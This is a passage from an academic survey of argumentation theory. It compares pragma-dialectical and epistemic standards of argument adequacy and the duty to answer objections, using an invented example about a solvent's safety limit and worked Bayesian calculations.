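Van Eemeren and Grootendorst judge the rules by two standards. A rule has problem validity if it helps people resolve differences of opinion, and conventional validity if the people who use it accept it. The duty to defend has problem validity because nobody can resolve a disagreement with someone who refuses to give reasons. It has conventional validity for the officer and the author if both agree to be bound by it. Garssen treats problem validity as more basic and conventional validity as a practical addition without which nobody would follow the rules.

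Argument schemes need problem validity too. For Garssen and van Laar, a scheme has it if it helps the parties criticise a claim in light of what they already accept. Their example is arguing for an action from its good consequences. This scheme comes with clear questions, such as whether the consequences are preferable. It suits people who think consequences decide practical matters, but it may have no problem validity for people who think only duties do. Garssen and van Laar say they are not asking whether the scheme leads to the best outcome.

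Siegel and Biro (2010), in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, notice a shift of emphasis here from resolving disputes to promoting criticism. The two aims can conflict, since a searching question may prolong a disagreement that an easier one would have ended. Siegel and Biro also point out that they and their two opponents never agreed on starting points before arguing about pragma-dialectics, and that few scholars or politicians ever do. Garssen answers that in practice such agreement tends to emerge as people argue.

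### Following every rule to an absurd conclusion

Neither standard excludes foolish beliefs from the starting points. Suppose two managers believe that a vapour is harmless as long as nobody can smell it. They disagree only about whether people can smell solvent X at 5 parts per million. One reports a trial in which ten workers breathed air containing that much solvent and noticed nothing. The other asks who measured the concentration, whether any workers had a cold, and whether they had grown used to the smell. She gets good answers and withdraws her doubt, so the managers agree that the level is safe.

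Both managers followed the rules, and the second questioned the trial well. But carbon monoxide has no smell and kills people, so the trial gives no reason to think the solvent safe. Siegel and Biro have raised this objection since 1992, using the example of two voters who agree that the most handsome candidate should win and argue only about which candidate that is. They add that people may share a bad rule of inference. Two gamblers, for example, may agree that a run of red at roulette makes black more likely on the next spin.

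Garssen and van Laar accept that the voters may argue from their shared premise, and even suggest that good looks might turn out to indicate political strength. They think people need argument most where they have no agreed way of telling which premises are true. A theory of argument should therefore explain how to reason well from whatever the parties accept, and leave it to the relevant disciplines to judge the premises. They deny that this makes the theory relativist, because the rules of discussion are the same for everyone even though the starting points vary.

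That last suggestion doesn't help the voters, who have no evidence for it. The managers are in a worse position, because toxicologists already know that smell is a poor guide to danger. Garssen and van Laar allow that particular settings may restrict the starting points, as when a court admits only legally obtained evidence. A regulator could similarly exclude the managers' premise about smell, but would have to know that it was false, which the rules of discussion don't establish.

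### The Münchhausen trilemma

Garssen and van Laar draw on critical rationalism, the philosophy of Karl Popper and Hans Albert, to explain why the parties need not justify their starting points. Critical rationalists think that people should expose their theories to criticism and discard those that fail, instead of trying to establish them. They reject what they call justificationism, the principle that one should seek a sufficient justification for every belief.

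Albert named his argument against that principle after Baron Münchhausen, who boasted of pulling himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair. Suppose the officer asks why she should trust Rao's measurements, and the author replies that an accredited laboratory made them. She then asks why she should trust the accreditation. If the author answers every such question with a new reason, the series never ends. If the author says that the accreditation is reliable because accredited laboratories get results like Rao's, the reasoning is circular. The only other option is to declare that some reason needs no support, which Albert regards as dogma.

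Garssen and van Laar conclude that arguing is a way of coping with criticism and can't provide foundations. In a critical discussion, the chain of reasons ends at whatever the two parties have agreed to accept. These starting points don't have to be certain, and anyone may dispute them on another occasion.

Siegel and Biro reply that a chain of reasons can end without being dogmatic. Somebody who watched the 2010 World Cup final, read about it afterwards and heard colleagues discussing it is justified in believing that Spain beat the Netherlands. This evidence could in principle be misleading, but unless there is some reason to suspect a hoax, it is reasonable to stop there. Garssen and van Laar had objected that an earlier version of this reply relied on nobody having challenged the evidence, which is a fact about a discussion. The objection had some force, because Siegel and Biro had written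 in 2008 that a reason is justified "absent some such further challenge". In 2010 they clarified that justification depends on whether there is a good reason for doubt, whether or not anyone raises it.

Lumer attacks the trilemma differently, arguing that it assumes the only acceptable justification is deduction from premises that are themselves already justified. A worker who sees the needle of a gas meter pointing to 5 doesn't infer this from earlier premises. Induction, in turn, lets people draw conclusions that contain more information than their evidence does. A critical rationalist can answer that the worker may have misread the meter, but Lumer doesn't claim that observation is infallible. The trilemma shows that people can't support every belief with a further argument, but not that no belief has any support. Garssen and van Laar need the second claim to replace justification with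 testing.

### Whether criticism can do without support

Critics also need premises. Siegel and Biro imagine someone claiming that Amsterdam is the most crowded city in Europe. One critic replies that it has the lowest population density of any European city, and another replies that it has many beautiful canals. Only the first reply, if true, counts against the claim, because it gives a reason to think the claim is false. If good criticism has to supply reasons, people who reject all positive support have no way to tell good criticism from bad.

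The same difficulty affects the phrase "coping with criticism". If coping only requires keeping to the rules, both sides may cope without either changing its mind. If it means that one side gives in, it amounts to persuasion. Siegel and Biro think persuasion is relevant to an argument's quality only if the side with the better reasons prevails, which is what an epistemic theorist would say.

Popper wrote that there are no good positive reasons, and in *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, Siegel (2024) infers that on this view even a devastating criticism gives nobody a good reason to drop a claim. Garssen had already stressed that critical rationalists look for contradictions, since a statement and its denial cannot both be true. But a contradiction shows only that at least one of the conflicting statements must be given up. If the officer shows that the author's claim conflicts with a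 starting point, the author must drop the claim only because the starting point is protected during the discussion, so the criticism is only as good as that starting point.

It is also unclear how much criticism the rules allow. According to Garssen and van Laar, a critic may ask critical questions, request clarification, allege a fallacy, or argue that the standpoint or one of its premises is false. Lumer reads the published rules as allowing a critic only to ask for justification. If he is right, the officer could ask what Rao's opinion rests on but couldn't present a study showing liver damage at 5 parts per million. The rules would then exclude rebutters, and a claim that survived the discussion would have passed a much easier test.

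### Does agreement tend towards the truth?

A defender of pragma-dialectics might grant that rule-governed agreement is sometimes mistaken but hold that it is usually right. *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth* (Botting, 2010) argues that, in certain conditions, agreement reached under the rules will tend towards well-founded conclusions in the long run. Botting is not a member of the Amsterdam school, and his claim goes beyond what Garssen and van Laar are willing to say. In his view, people bring accumulated experience to a discussion, and their mistakes eventually become apparent. Two gamblers who expect black after a run of red will see their predictions fail and then have to either give up their rule or deny what they saw.

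Lumer answers that most gamblers believe only that black is more likely, which no single spin can refute. Showing that they are wrong might require the results of thousands of spins or an explanation of statistical independence, and the gamblers may not accept either as a starting point. He also points out that in science, trained people write down their results and criticise one another's methods over generations, while most ordinary discussions are short and soon forgotten.

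He grants Botting that a conclusion agreed on after discussion may be true slightly more than half the time, because many people follow sound standards of reasoning much of the time. He declines to guess whether it is. If it is, he attributes this to the participants' standards, which pragma-dialectical rules permit but don't require. Botting had already conceded that rules with such standards built in might lead to the truth more often, and that the rule on retracting undefended claims is too strict. *Pragma-Dialectics Epistemologized* (Botting 2012) continued the exchange, beginning with the question of what argument is for.

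Neither of them has measured how often the conclusions people agree on in this way are true. Without that measurement, an outsider can infer little from two people's agreement under good rules, unless the outsider also knows what they started from.

### Quasi-resolutions and what survival is worth

Siegel renewed the objection in 2023, and Garssen addressed half of it by distinguishing a resolution from a "quasi-resolution". If the parties overlook a flaw in the reasoning or use an inadmissible scheme, they reach only a quasi-resolution, and their difference remains unresolved. The gamblers' agreement would therefore not count as a resolution. Garssen adds that participants almost never notice a quasi-resolution at the time. Someone discovers it in hindsight, or an outsider points it out.

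This reply strengthens the theory but makes agreement less important. An outsider who says the gamblers have reasoned badly is applying a standard that neither of them accepted. Siegel concludes that problem validity, understood as a matter between the parties, isn't enough for a respectable resolution.

Garssen makes no similar provision for false starting points. He says that no theory of argument has criteria for infallibly identifying true beliefs, and that people will often have to consult experts. But Siegel and Biro have never asked for infallible criteria, and Siegel replies that everyone in the debate is a fallibilist. The managers could have learned from a toxicology textbook that smell is a bad test.

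Garssen also thinks pragma-dialecticians have been misread. They call a standpoint tenable when it survives a critical discussion, but they do not claim that it is justified. Siegel asks why anyone should then care about tenability. If tenability gives people no reason to accept a claim, the officer could admit that the author's claim is tenable and still reject it.

Garssen and van Laar describe a case in which the result of a discussion would matter to someone who took no part in it. A reader has the records of two discussions, one in which the author successfully defended the claim that the level is safe and one in which somebody else failed to defend the opposite claim. She accepts all the starting points, thinks they include everything relevant, and thinks the participants made the right moves and broke no rules. Garssen and van Laar expect her to prefer the claim that was successfully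 defended. That seems reasonable, but a reader who has checked all of this has already assessed the premises and the reasoning for herself.

### What each side has conceded

Garssen and van Laar say that a successful defence shows only that a standpoint holds up against a particular critic with particular commitments. In their view, a critical discussion does not aim to find out whether the standpoint is acceptable "as such", although its participants may. They also confirm that pragma-dialecticians reject even modest justification that stops short of certainty, and that they use terms such as "justificatory force" in their own sense. Siegel and Biro think this concedes their main criticism, while Garssen and van Laar think it describes what the theory was always for.

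Siegel and Biro accept that the rules set a real standard for conducting discussions, and they call pragma-dialectics the most sophisticated account of critical discussion available. Lumer concedes that a correct argument may be useless for convincing someone who lacks the knowledge to follow it. He too wants discussions to end in agreement, ideally on the justification as well as the conclusion.

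Both sides have suggested that their theories could work together. To identify circular reasoning, Garssen and van Laar need to explain when a premise depends on the conclusion it supports, and they would welcome help from epistemology in doing so. But the two sides would still judge the managers' agreement about solvent X differently. Garssen and van Laar would find no fault with how the managers argued and would refer the premise about smell to toxicologists. Siegel and Biro would call the managers' argument bad, no matter who accepts its premises.

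## Adequacy as good premises and evidence

The managers who relied on smell shared a premise, discussed the matter fairly and both accepted the result, but they had no reason to think that a vapour nobody can smell is harmless. Epistemic theorists think that arguments should supply such reasons, so they judge an argument by whether someone could use it to gain knowledge or justified belief.

### What arguments are for

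Biro and Siegel accept that people also argue to persuade each other and to settle disputes, but hold that both uses rely on giving reasons for belief. Someone who persuades by argument offers reasons for adopting a belief, and people who settle a dispute by argument look for reasons to agree on one belief over another.

Believing a claim means believing that it is true. From this, Biro and Siegel infer that a reason for believing a claim is a reason to think it true, and that good arguments therefore aim at the truth, although some miss it. Lumer's standard is broader, since he calls a conclusion acceptable if it is true, highly probable or close to the truth. In *Introduction*, Lumer (2005) thinks Plato was wrong to reject merely probable reasoning, because every decision depends on uncertain assumptions about the future. For example, a safety officer who demanded certainty about solvent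 X could never set a limit for it.

Biro and Siegel also argue that if an argument's quality depended on its audience's beliefs, nobody could follow the advice to use only good arguments. People usually start arguing without knowing exactly what their audience believes, so they couldn't tell in advance whether an argument was good. This overstates the difficulty a little, since speakers can often guess what their listeners believe. The argument is stronger for a written report that strangers may read for years.

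### The argument, the speaker and the reader

On Biro and Siegel's objective version, an argument's quality depends on what support is available in the situation, regardless of what the people using it believe. They discuss an example from Sinnott-Armstrong: Ohio is the Buckeye State; Mary lives in Ohio; so Mary lives in the Buckeye State. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that using this argument on a listener who denies that Ohio is the Buckeye State begs the question. Biro and Siegel think that it would be pointless, but that the argument is still good because people can find out Ohio's nickname without first knowing where Mary lives. The speaker needs a further argument about the nickname. Similarly, the Rao argument is no worse when a reader wrongly believes that Rao is a botanist.

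Alvin Goldman, who studied how social practices spread knowledge, added conditions on the speaker. Lumer reports that Goldman requires the speaker to be justified in believing the premises and to believe the conclusion, which the premises must strongly support. Goldman's fuller list also covers the audience, who should accept the premises, be able to follow the reasoning and know of no defeater. By Goldman's standard, a careless author who never read Rao's work has not argued well, even if that work supports the conclusion.

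The speaker's own justification matters when the audience can't check the reasons. Jurors, for example, often have to treat an expert witness's confidence as evidence. Lumer proposes that the listener should then multiply the speaker's probability for the conclusion by the listener's estimate of the speaker's reliability. If the report's author is 80% sure that the level is safe, and a reader puts the author's reliability at 90%, the reader should be 72% sure.

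Taken literally, this rule is too harsh. A reader who didn't trust the author at all would have to give the conclusion a probability of zero, as if the author's unreliability proved the solvent dangerous. It would make more sense for her to return to the view she held before reading the report. This problem doesn't affect Lumer's broader point that Goldman combines two ways of learning from an argument. A juror who relies on a witness needs the witness to have good grounds, but a reader who can check the reasons herself doesn't need the author to have them, and she could learn just as much from an argument she thought of on her own.

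In *The Epistemological Theory of Argument*, Lumer builds his own version around this second kind of reader. He compares an argument to a tool, which has to be sound in itself and also suit the job, since even an excellent wood drill will not go through concrete. He requires an argument to be sound in itself, or "argumentatively valid", which it is if it guarantees that the conclusion is acceptable. He also requires it to suit the particular reader, which it does if she already has justified belief in the premises and can follow the steps.

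He compares such an argument to a checklist. Every good argument relies on a general principle that states when a claim is acceptable. For deduction, the principle is that a claim is true if true premises logically imply it. For testimony and expert opinion, it is that a claim is true if somebody has correctly verified it. The premises state that the principle's conditions hold in the case at hand. The reader works out which principle the argument relies on, checks the conditions one by one, and accepts the conclusion if they all hold. She then has convinced herself, with the author's guidance. The principle must also usually lead to acceptable conclusions, so the managers' rule about smell would fail even if every manager in the country accepted it.

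An expert-opinion argument requires that the expert discovered the claim by sound means and that it reached the reader reliably. In one of Lumer's examples, the evidence for a claim about the holidays of Roman farm slaves is a passage in Columella. A specialist knows that Columella owned a farm, that he wrote carefully about agriculture and that his work survives in well-edited texts. Other readers have to assume most of this, and Lumer considers such arguments rather weak because they require so many assumptions.

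Another example from Lumer (2026), *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument*, shows how easily the route can fail. The example is the argument that Socrates is mortal because Plato describes in the *Phaedo* how he witnessed Socrates' death. But the narrator of the *Phaedo* says that Plato was not there and was probably ill. The conclusion is true, and other evidence supports it, but the argument fails for the same reason the Rao argument would if the report had misquoted Rao.

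### Which standard comes first

Siegel accepts other standards for acts of arguing and for discussions, but he holds that epistemic standards have conceptual priority. He argues that acts of arguing and discussions both contain arguments in the basic sense, as sets of propositions. He also argues that putting forward reasons means making a case for a claim, and that a good case gives people good reason to accept the claim. Judging whether they have good reason to accept it is an epistemic matter.

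Lumer (2023), in *Justifying the Epistemological Theory of Argumentation*, accepts the first step but thinks the second begs the question. A theorist of rhetoric can agree that arguments consist of reasons and say that a good reason is one that convinces, while a pragma-dialectician can say it is one that obliges the other party to agree under the rules both parties have adopted. Lumer believes that dictionaries and the history of the word "argument" favour the epistemic meaning. But people can change what a word means, so its meaning can't show that one kind of standard is more important than another.

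Lumer's own case is instrumental. People need true beliefs to find their way in the world and to plan, and arguments help them acquire, organize and share such beliefs. If Rao withdraws the study, an officer who remembers that she accepted the limit because of it will know to reconsider the limit and any ventilation plan based on it. She can also give her reasons to a colleague, who can check them. Lumer accepts that other tools are sometimes better. Someone talking a terrorist into surrender may do best with premises that only the terrorist believes, and diplomats often need a compromise more than a proof. He thinks such situations are much rarer than those in which people want to know what is true.

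Lumer goes further and claims that arguments built to epistemic standards yield the highest proportion of true beliefs that humans can obtain. He offers no measurements, but argues that epistemic standards refer to the conditions under which a conclusion is true or probable, while rules for persuasion or agreement do not. This supports the more modest claim that people who want the truth do better to use standards designed for finding it.

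Siegel doubts that usefulness is the right foundation. Lumer quotes him as saying that the epistemic theory is chiefly concerned with the support that reasons give a belief, and only secondarily with gains in true belief. Lumer replies that he can't see why this support should lead to true beliefs unless people designed their standards of support to do so. He thinks Siegel is looking for a kind of rationality that instrumental reasoning already relies on. Siegel has a point, because anyone who concludes that epistemic standards are useful must have weighed the evidence for their usefulness. But, as Lumer complained, this does not give the theorist of rhetoric a reason to care about evidence.

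Lumer's instrumental case may be enough for the question of adequacy. It assumes that the person considering a claim cares whether it is true. The officer deciding whether to accept that 5 parts per million is safe does care, because workers will breathe the air, though a negotiator drafting a joint statement might not.

Lumer also objects, on practical grounds, that Siegel describes the premises of a good argument as ones that "support" or "warrant" the conclusion but gives no way to tell whether they do. Knowing that Rao's statement should support the conclusion doesn't help the officer decide how much support it gives.

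### From evidence to probability

For most defeasible arguments, Lumer answers this question with the probability calculus. His conditions amount to a principle with three parts. A reader may give a conclusion a certain probability if:

- that probability follows from her evidence base by the probability calculus;
- the base contains no better information on the matter;
- the base is itself rational, meaning that it consists of justified beliefs and that its starting probabilities are correct.

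Lumer illustrates the second part with Helen, who is 40 and a heavy smoker. Someone might know the life expectancy of 40-year-old women in general and of those who smoke heavily. Both figures are true, but they support conflicting predictions about Helen. The person must use the second figure because it takes into account more of what they know about her. Likewise, if a witness names the culprit but a genetic test contradicts the witness, an investigator must find an explanation that covers both the testimony and the test result.

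Arguments from expert opinion depend on how often the source is wrong, according to Lumer. The Rao argument can show how this works, though all the figures that follow are invented. Suppose that before hearing from Rao, the officer thinks solvent X is as likely to be safe at 5 parts per million as not, so her starting probability is 0.5. Suppose too that toxicologists say "safe" in 90% of the cases where a level is safe and in 20% of those where it is unsafe. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives:

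P(safe, given that Rao says "safe") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

To do the same calculation with whole numbers, suppose that 100 of 200 solvents are safe and 100 are not. If toxicologists call 90 of the safe ones and 20 of the unsafe ones "safe", then 90 of their 110 "safe" verdicts are right, or about 82%.

The officer then learns that the maker of solvent X pays Rao. Suppose that toxicologists paid by a solvent's maker say "safe" in 95% of safe cases and 60% of unsafe ones. For the same 200 solvents, they would say "safe" correctly 95 times and mistakenly 60 times, so the probability that the level is safe falls to 95 out of 155, or about 0.61. The officer can no longer use the general figure once she has this more specific one, just like the person who knows that Helen smokes.

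The starting probability also matters. If only one solvent in ten were safe at such a level, the 200 would include 20 safe ones and 180 unsafe ones. Toxicologists in general would give 18 correct favourable verdicts and 36 mistaken ones, so Rao's word would raise the probability of safety only to one in three. A reader who started from 0.5 without any grounds would overestimate the support even if they calculated correctly. This is why Lumer requires correct starting probabilities.

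### How a payment undercuts an argument

Learning about the payment lowers the probability that the solvent is safe from 0.82 to 0.61, but the payment is not itself evidence that the solvent is dangerous. If the officer heard about it before Rao said anything, and makers of safe and unsafe solvents were equally likely to hire toxicologists, the probability would stay at 0.5. The payment matters only because it weakens the support Rao's statement gives to the claim that the solvent is safe, as one would expect of an undercutter.

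A study that found liver damage at 5 parts per million would work differently. Suppose such a finding turns up in 5% of safe cases and 60% of unsafe ones, and that errors in these studies are independent of errors in toxicologists' verdicts. The study would then be a rebutter, because it would lower the probability of safety whether or not Rao had spoken.

| What the officer knows (invented figures) | Probability that the level is safe |
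|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 0.50 |
| The maker pays Rao, who has not yet given a verdict | 0.50 |
| Rao says "safe" | 0.82 |
| Rao says "safe", and the maker pays Rao | 0.61 |
| A study found liver damage | 0.08 |
| Rao says "safe", and a study found liver damage | 0.27 |

The payment only partly undercuts the argument, since Rao's verdict still raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.61. It would undercut the argument completely if paid toxicologists said "safe" equally often in safe and dangerous cases, because a favourable verdict would then carry no information. The payment would also partly rebut the conclusion if makers were more likely to hire toxicologists when they had something to hide, since the hiring would then be evidence of danger.

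Probably nobody has counted how often toxicologists call unsafe levels safe. Lumer answers that people can replace everyday expressions such as "very likely" with rough numbers, but rough numbers can give a wide range of results. If toxicologists call between 10% and 40% of unsafe levels safe, and the other figures stay the same, the probability after Rao's statement ranges from 0.90 down to 0.69. The calculation can't settle the matter without better data, but it shows that the officer needs to find out how often toxicologists call unsafe levels safe, which matters more here than how often they call safe levels safe.

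### Advice for people who are arguing

In *Useful Argumentation*, Brian Huss defends a consensus theory much like pragma-dialectics and objects that epistemic theorists give no advice people can use while arguing. He takes the epistemic advice to be that people should use only justified premises and good inferences, and points out that honest arguers already believe they do this. Gamblers who think that the last ten rolls of the dice affect the next one consider this a good inference, so the advice would not lead them to drop it. On the consensus theory, people should avoid any premise or inference that another participant rejects. If someone who understands probability joins the gamblers and objects to their inference, the gamblers know to stop using it.

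An epistemic theorist could hand the gamblers a list of fallacies. Huss accepts that they could follow it, but he raises a dilemma. If the gamblers can't see why the inference is bad, the list won't motivate them to give it up. If they can see why, they will agree to avoid it, and a consensus theorist would have told them to do the same.

Epistemic advice can be more specific than the first half of the dilemma implies. "Find out who pays Rao" gives an honest reader a step she might otherwise have skipped, and the calculation shows why it is worth taking. Agreement also matters less than the second half implies. A gambler who plays alone and realises that dice have no memory has the same reason to drop the inference as one in a group. The gamblers agree because each of them has seen the mistake, and agreeing to keep the inference would not have improved their predictions.

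Huss is more convincing when he says that it is useless to keep asserting a premise the other person denies, however well justified it is. He calls this antagonistic question begging, and thinks it is how debates about abortion often turn into shouting matches. Epistemic theorists can accept this, even though they seem committed to saying that the side with the justified premise is arguing well. Lumer requires that the reader already have justified belief in the premises, and Biro and Siegel would call an argument from a disputed premise pointless. All three can therefore advise an author to look for premises that the audience accepts, without holding that acceptance makes a premise good.

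Huss also concedes that the epistemic approach works fairly well for judging arguments after people have made them, though he considers this less important than giving advice. But judging is the whole task for someone who reads a finished report and can't question its author. For one-sided arguments, Huss says an author should use only premises that both author and audience believe. That rule does not help a reader decide whether to believe the premises.

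Huss's last objection concerns how strict the epistemic standard should be. Two people looking for their car in a large car park assume that their senses are working and that cars don't vanish. In a philosophy class on scepticism, they would have to defend these assumptions. If epistemic theorists always demand such a defence, almost every ordinary argument is bad. Huss thinks that if they instead let the standard vary with the context, it could vary only with the assumptions of the people involved, which would make the theory in effect a consensus theory.

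But people's evidence also varies, and it is distinct from what they assume. The two drivers have years of experience finding cars where they left them and no reason to think today is different. The managers take their belief about smell for granted just as firmly, but have no comparable evidence for it. An epistemic theorist can therefore make the standard depend on evidence rather than on agreement, but must then say whose evidence counts.

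### Whose evidence counts

Suppose one reader knows only what Rao said, and another also knows who pays Rao. The first puts the probability that the limit is safe at 0.82 and the second puts it at 0.61, and neither has made a mistake. If the factory will adopt the limit only when that probability is at least 0.8, the first reader should accept the argument and the second should not.

Richard Feldman, another epistemic theorist, would say that the argument is good for one reader and not for the other. On the definition Lumer quotes, an argument is good for a person if they are justified in believing its premises and in believing that the premises are properly connected to the conclusion, and if nothing defeats the argument for them. Biro and Siegel count Feldman as an ally of their objective version, while Lumer treats his definition as a subjective one. Both descriptions are understandable,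 because Feldman's test depends on what a person is justified in believing rather than on what they happen to believe, yet its result can still differ from one person to the next.

Lumer mainly objects that Feldman's definition doesn't tell readers what to check. To find out whether Rao's statement supports the conclusion, the officer has to look at the statement, Rao's record and the other evidence. If she asks instead whether she is justified in believing that the statement supports it, she has to look at the same evidence again. Lumer therefore defines an argument's validity relative to an evidence base instead of a person. Anyone can check whether a conclusion follows from a given base, and each reader can then ask whether that base matches her own.

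Lumer adds that, strictly speaking, an arguer should state the evidence base of every non-deductive argument. The report's author could write that the level is probably safe "on the published studies, without information about who paid for them". A reader who knew about the payment would then see immediately that the argument omitted something she knew. If the author also knew about the payment and left it out, the argument might be good for an uninformed reader but not for the author. Lumer says that an arguer in this position should add the missing information and change the argument.

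These requirements allow a reader to have too little evidence. Someone who has read one page about solvent X can easily meet the condition that her base contain no better information. Walton and Godden faced the same difficulty when they let people close an evaluation relative to a file, since the file might contain too little evidence. Biro and Siegel's version does better because it counts evidence that people could find but have not looked for. The club's bylaw in the Twardowski example counts because it is not secret, even though the arguer has never heard of it. By the same reasoning, an entry in a public register of Rao's employers should count against the argument even before anyone reads it. But it is unclear how difficult evidence can be to find before it stops counting. A memo in the maker's locked safe is also evidence about solvent X, and it would be odd to blame a reader for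 not considering it.

Whether to look for more evidence is a separate question from what to believe on the present evidence. Suppose that a quarter of the toxicologists who give verdicts on solvents work for the makers, and that this share is the same for safe and unsafe solvents. If toxicologists as a whole say "safe" in 90% of safe cases and 20% of unsafe ones, the independent ones must say it in about 88% and 7%. Looking up Rao's employer will therefore change the officer's probability that the solvent is safe to about 0.93 if Rao is independent and 0.61 if not. Her present figure of 0.82 is correct for what she knows and just above the factory's threshold. But one quick search could reverse the decision, so she should do it before workers start breathing the solvent. As with Becker's check for missing critical questions, though, she can do this calculation only for possibilities that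 have occurred to her.

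## Adequacy as both: the duty to answer known objections

A reader can look for defeaters only where she thinks to look. The author of a report usually knows the subject better, including the objections others have raised to the conclusion. Ralph Johnson holds that answering those objections is part of the author's job. On his view, an argument needs an "illative core", the premises and the conclusion they support, and a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer replies to objections and deals with alternative positions.

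*Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal* (Aikin 2018) sets out Johnson's reasoning in two steps. People argue to persuade each other rationally, and the persuasion must both be rational and look rational to the person being persuaded. Johnson calls this requirement "manifest rationality". An argument won't look rational to people who have unanswered objections, so the arguer has to answer them.

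Nobody needs to be present to raise the objections. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, Johnson says he mainly has in mind written texts such as editorials, articles and books. One of his models is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argues that governments should not suppress opinions, because anyone who silences an opinion assumes they can't be wrong about it. He then imagines an opponent replying that governments act on their own judgement in everything they do, and assume no more infallibility when they ban an error than in any other public act. Mill answers that they assume much more.

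Johnson's view therefore combines parts of the dialogical and epistemic accounts. Like Walton, he thinks an argument can be inadequate because the arguer hasn't answered an objection. But an arguer can meet this obligation without a dialogue, as Mill did when writing alone, with no turns, agreed rules or second party. Johnson also requires the core to have true, acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises, so an argument with bad evidence is inadequate even if the arguer answers objections well.

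In *Arguing Forever?*, Govier (1997) gives a reason for wanting the dialectical tier that has little to do with appearances. Acceptable premises may be false, and sufficient grounds don't guarantee a conclusion, so two people can have cogent arguments for opposite conclusions. A reader who sees only a cogent argument that 5 parts per million is safe can't tell whether somebody else has an equally cogent argument that it isn't.

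Govier also cites interviews that the psychologist Deanna Kuhn held with 160 people aged 14 to 70 about the causes of unemployment, failure at school and reoffending. Half of them couldn't state an objection to their own view. One person, asked what somebody who disagreed might say, thought they would say the same thing. These results suggest that many people won't consider objections unless somebody raises them, but they don't show that an argument is bad if its author left the objections out.

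### Which objections?

Govier supports the idea of a tier but finds ten difficulties with Johnson's version, and later writers have taken up two of them. One is how to decide which objections an arguer must answer. If arguers must answer all of them, a case that is complete one day may be incomplete the next because somebody has thought of a new objection.

Govier therefore distinguishes an Exhaustive Case from a Good Case. Both need a cogent main argument. For an Exhaustive Case, the author must also answer every objection and alternative position that anyone has raised so far, either by rebutting it or by amending the argument. For a Good Case, the author needs to answer only the significant ones. An objection can be significant because it would ruin the argument if it were correct, or because the audience takes it seriously. Govier says the author should answer even a silly objection if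 the audience finds it important. She considers judging significance by logical strength alone, but fears that authors would then decide in their own favour.

In *Commentary on Govier* (1997), Johnson accepts the Good Case but distrusts relying on an audience to decide which objections are significant. Its members disagree about what is serious, and they may all be unaware of a worthwhile objection. The two camps' dispute over "acceptable" premises thus extends to significant objections. Govier's test depends largely on what readers think, while Johnson wants one that would identify a damaging objection even if no reader had noticed it.

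Johnson proposed such a test in *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations* (Johnson 2001). Under this test, arguers have a duty to respond to each objection in proportion to its power to undermine the argument, but not to objections they can't be expected to know about. The philosopher John Searle had told Johnson that answering everyone who objected to Searle's views would leave him no time for anything else. For people in Searle's position, Johnson recommends dealing first with full critiques of the argument, then specific criticisms, objections without supporting reasons, alternative positions, favourable assessments, and finally questions and requests for clarification.

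The principle is better than the ranking, which would put "Did Rao test solvent X or something with a similar name?" last because it is only a question, even though the answer could leave the argument with no support. But the principle is harder to apply than it looks, because the author must already have judged how much each objection could undermine the argument. Johnson says he can't deal with that problem in the paper. An author who underestimates a strong objection will skip it in good conscience, which is close to the bias Govier was worried about.

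### Does every answer need its own tier?

The other difficulty is a regress, because an answer to an objection is itself an argument. If every argument needs a dialectical tier, the answer needs one, and so do the answers in that tier. In a 1999 passage that Johnson quotes, Govier says the tier would become "a staircase that mounts forever".

Govier had already considered two ways to stop the regress. If any response counts as an answer, the author could satisfy the duty by mentioning an objection and dismissing it. If answers need only good premises, the regress stops, but a cogent answer can face a cogent objection just as the main argument can. She eventually accepts that arguing may go on indefinitely, and thinks this fits the fact that people rarely reach a final answer to questions worth arguing about.

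Johnson makes three replies. First, he says that only the paradigm case of argument needs a tier. Second, he argues that whatever excuses people from supporting every premise will also excuse them from defending every answer. Third, he expects the regress to look less threatening once theorists specify what belongs in the tier. He suggests three criteria for this, which are that the author must choose the appropriate objections, represent each one accurately and answer it adequately. He adds that theorists are still in "uncharted territory" on how to choose the objections.

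Johnson has not always limited the tier requirement to the paradigm case of an argument. In 1997 he told Govier that he was defining something like the paradigm case, and compared an argument without a tier to a two-storey house without its second storey. But his 2000 book *Manifest Rationality* defined an argument as something that has a tier. According to McMaster University's *Ralph Johnson*, a set of notes on the book, he changed this in 2002 to say that a paradigm case has one. He admits that the book was confusing on this point.

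The retreat stops the regress, because the answers in the tier no longer have to be paradigm cases. But if an answer can be good enough without a tier, it is hard to see why the main argument can't be. The Rao argument might be an adequate argument of this plainer kind. Botting (2015), in *Interpreting the norms of rational persuasion*, keeps some value for the tier by grading arguments. A good argument whose author argues well and deals with objections ranks highest, and the same argument without answers to objections ranks just below it. That ranking seems fair, but the safety officer can't tell from it whether she may accept an argument of the second grade. For that, she needs to know when leaving out an answer makes an argument inadequate.

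### Aikin's derivation from defeat

Aikin thinks the duty to answer objections follows from the way defeaters work. His derivation goes roughly like this:

1. A reader is justified in believing a conclusion on the basis of some evidence, such as Rao's word.
2. Adding a defeater to her evidence would remove that justification. To count as a defeater, a claim must be true or the reader must be justified in believing it.
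3. A reader who is aware of a defeater and has no answer to it is therefore not justified in accepting the conclusion, however good the original evidence was.
4. An argument meant to justify the conclusion to her must supply a reply, which is information that makes her justified again even with the defeater included.
5. Supplying such replies is what Johnson calls the dialectical tier.

A reply can restore the original justification or provide a new one. Suppose the officer has read that the maker of solvent X pays Rao. The author might show that the newspaper confused Rao with another toxicologist of the same name. Aikin calls this a restoring reply, because the conclusion rests on Rao's word again. Or the author might leave the payment unchallenged and cite an independent laboratory that got the same result. This is a re-establishing reply, since the laboratory's work now provides the justification.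 The difference matters to the officer because, after a re-establishing reply, she needs to examine the laboratory's study as carefully as she would have examined Rao's.

Aikin uses the derivation against critics who consider the tier unnecessary. Jonathan Adler says that answering objections is commendable but not required, and that a requirement would burden arguers who have limited time and can rely on others to do part of the work. Amy Ohler argues that responding to criticism one knows to be misguided is irrational. Liang and Xie add that answering bad objections is unlikely to improve an argument.

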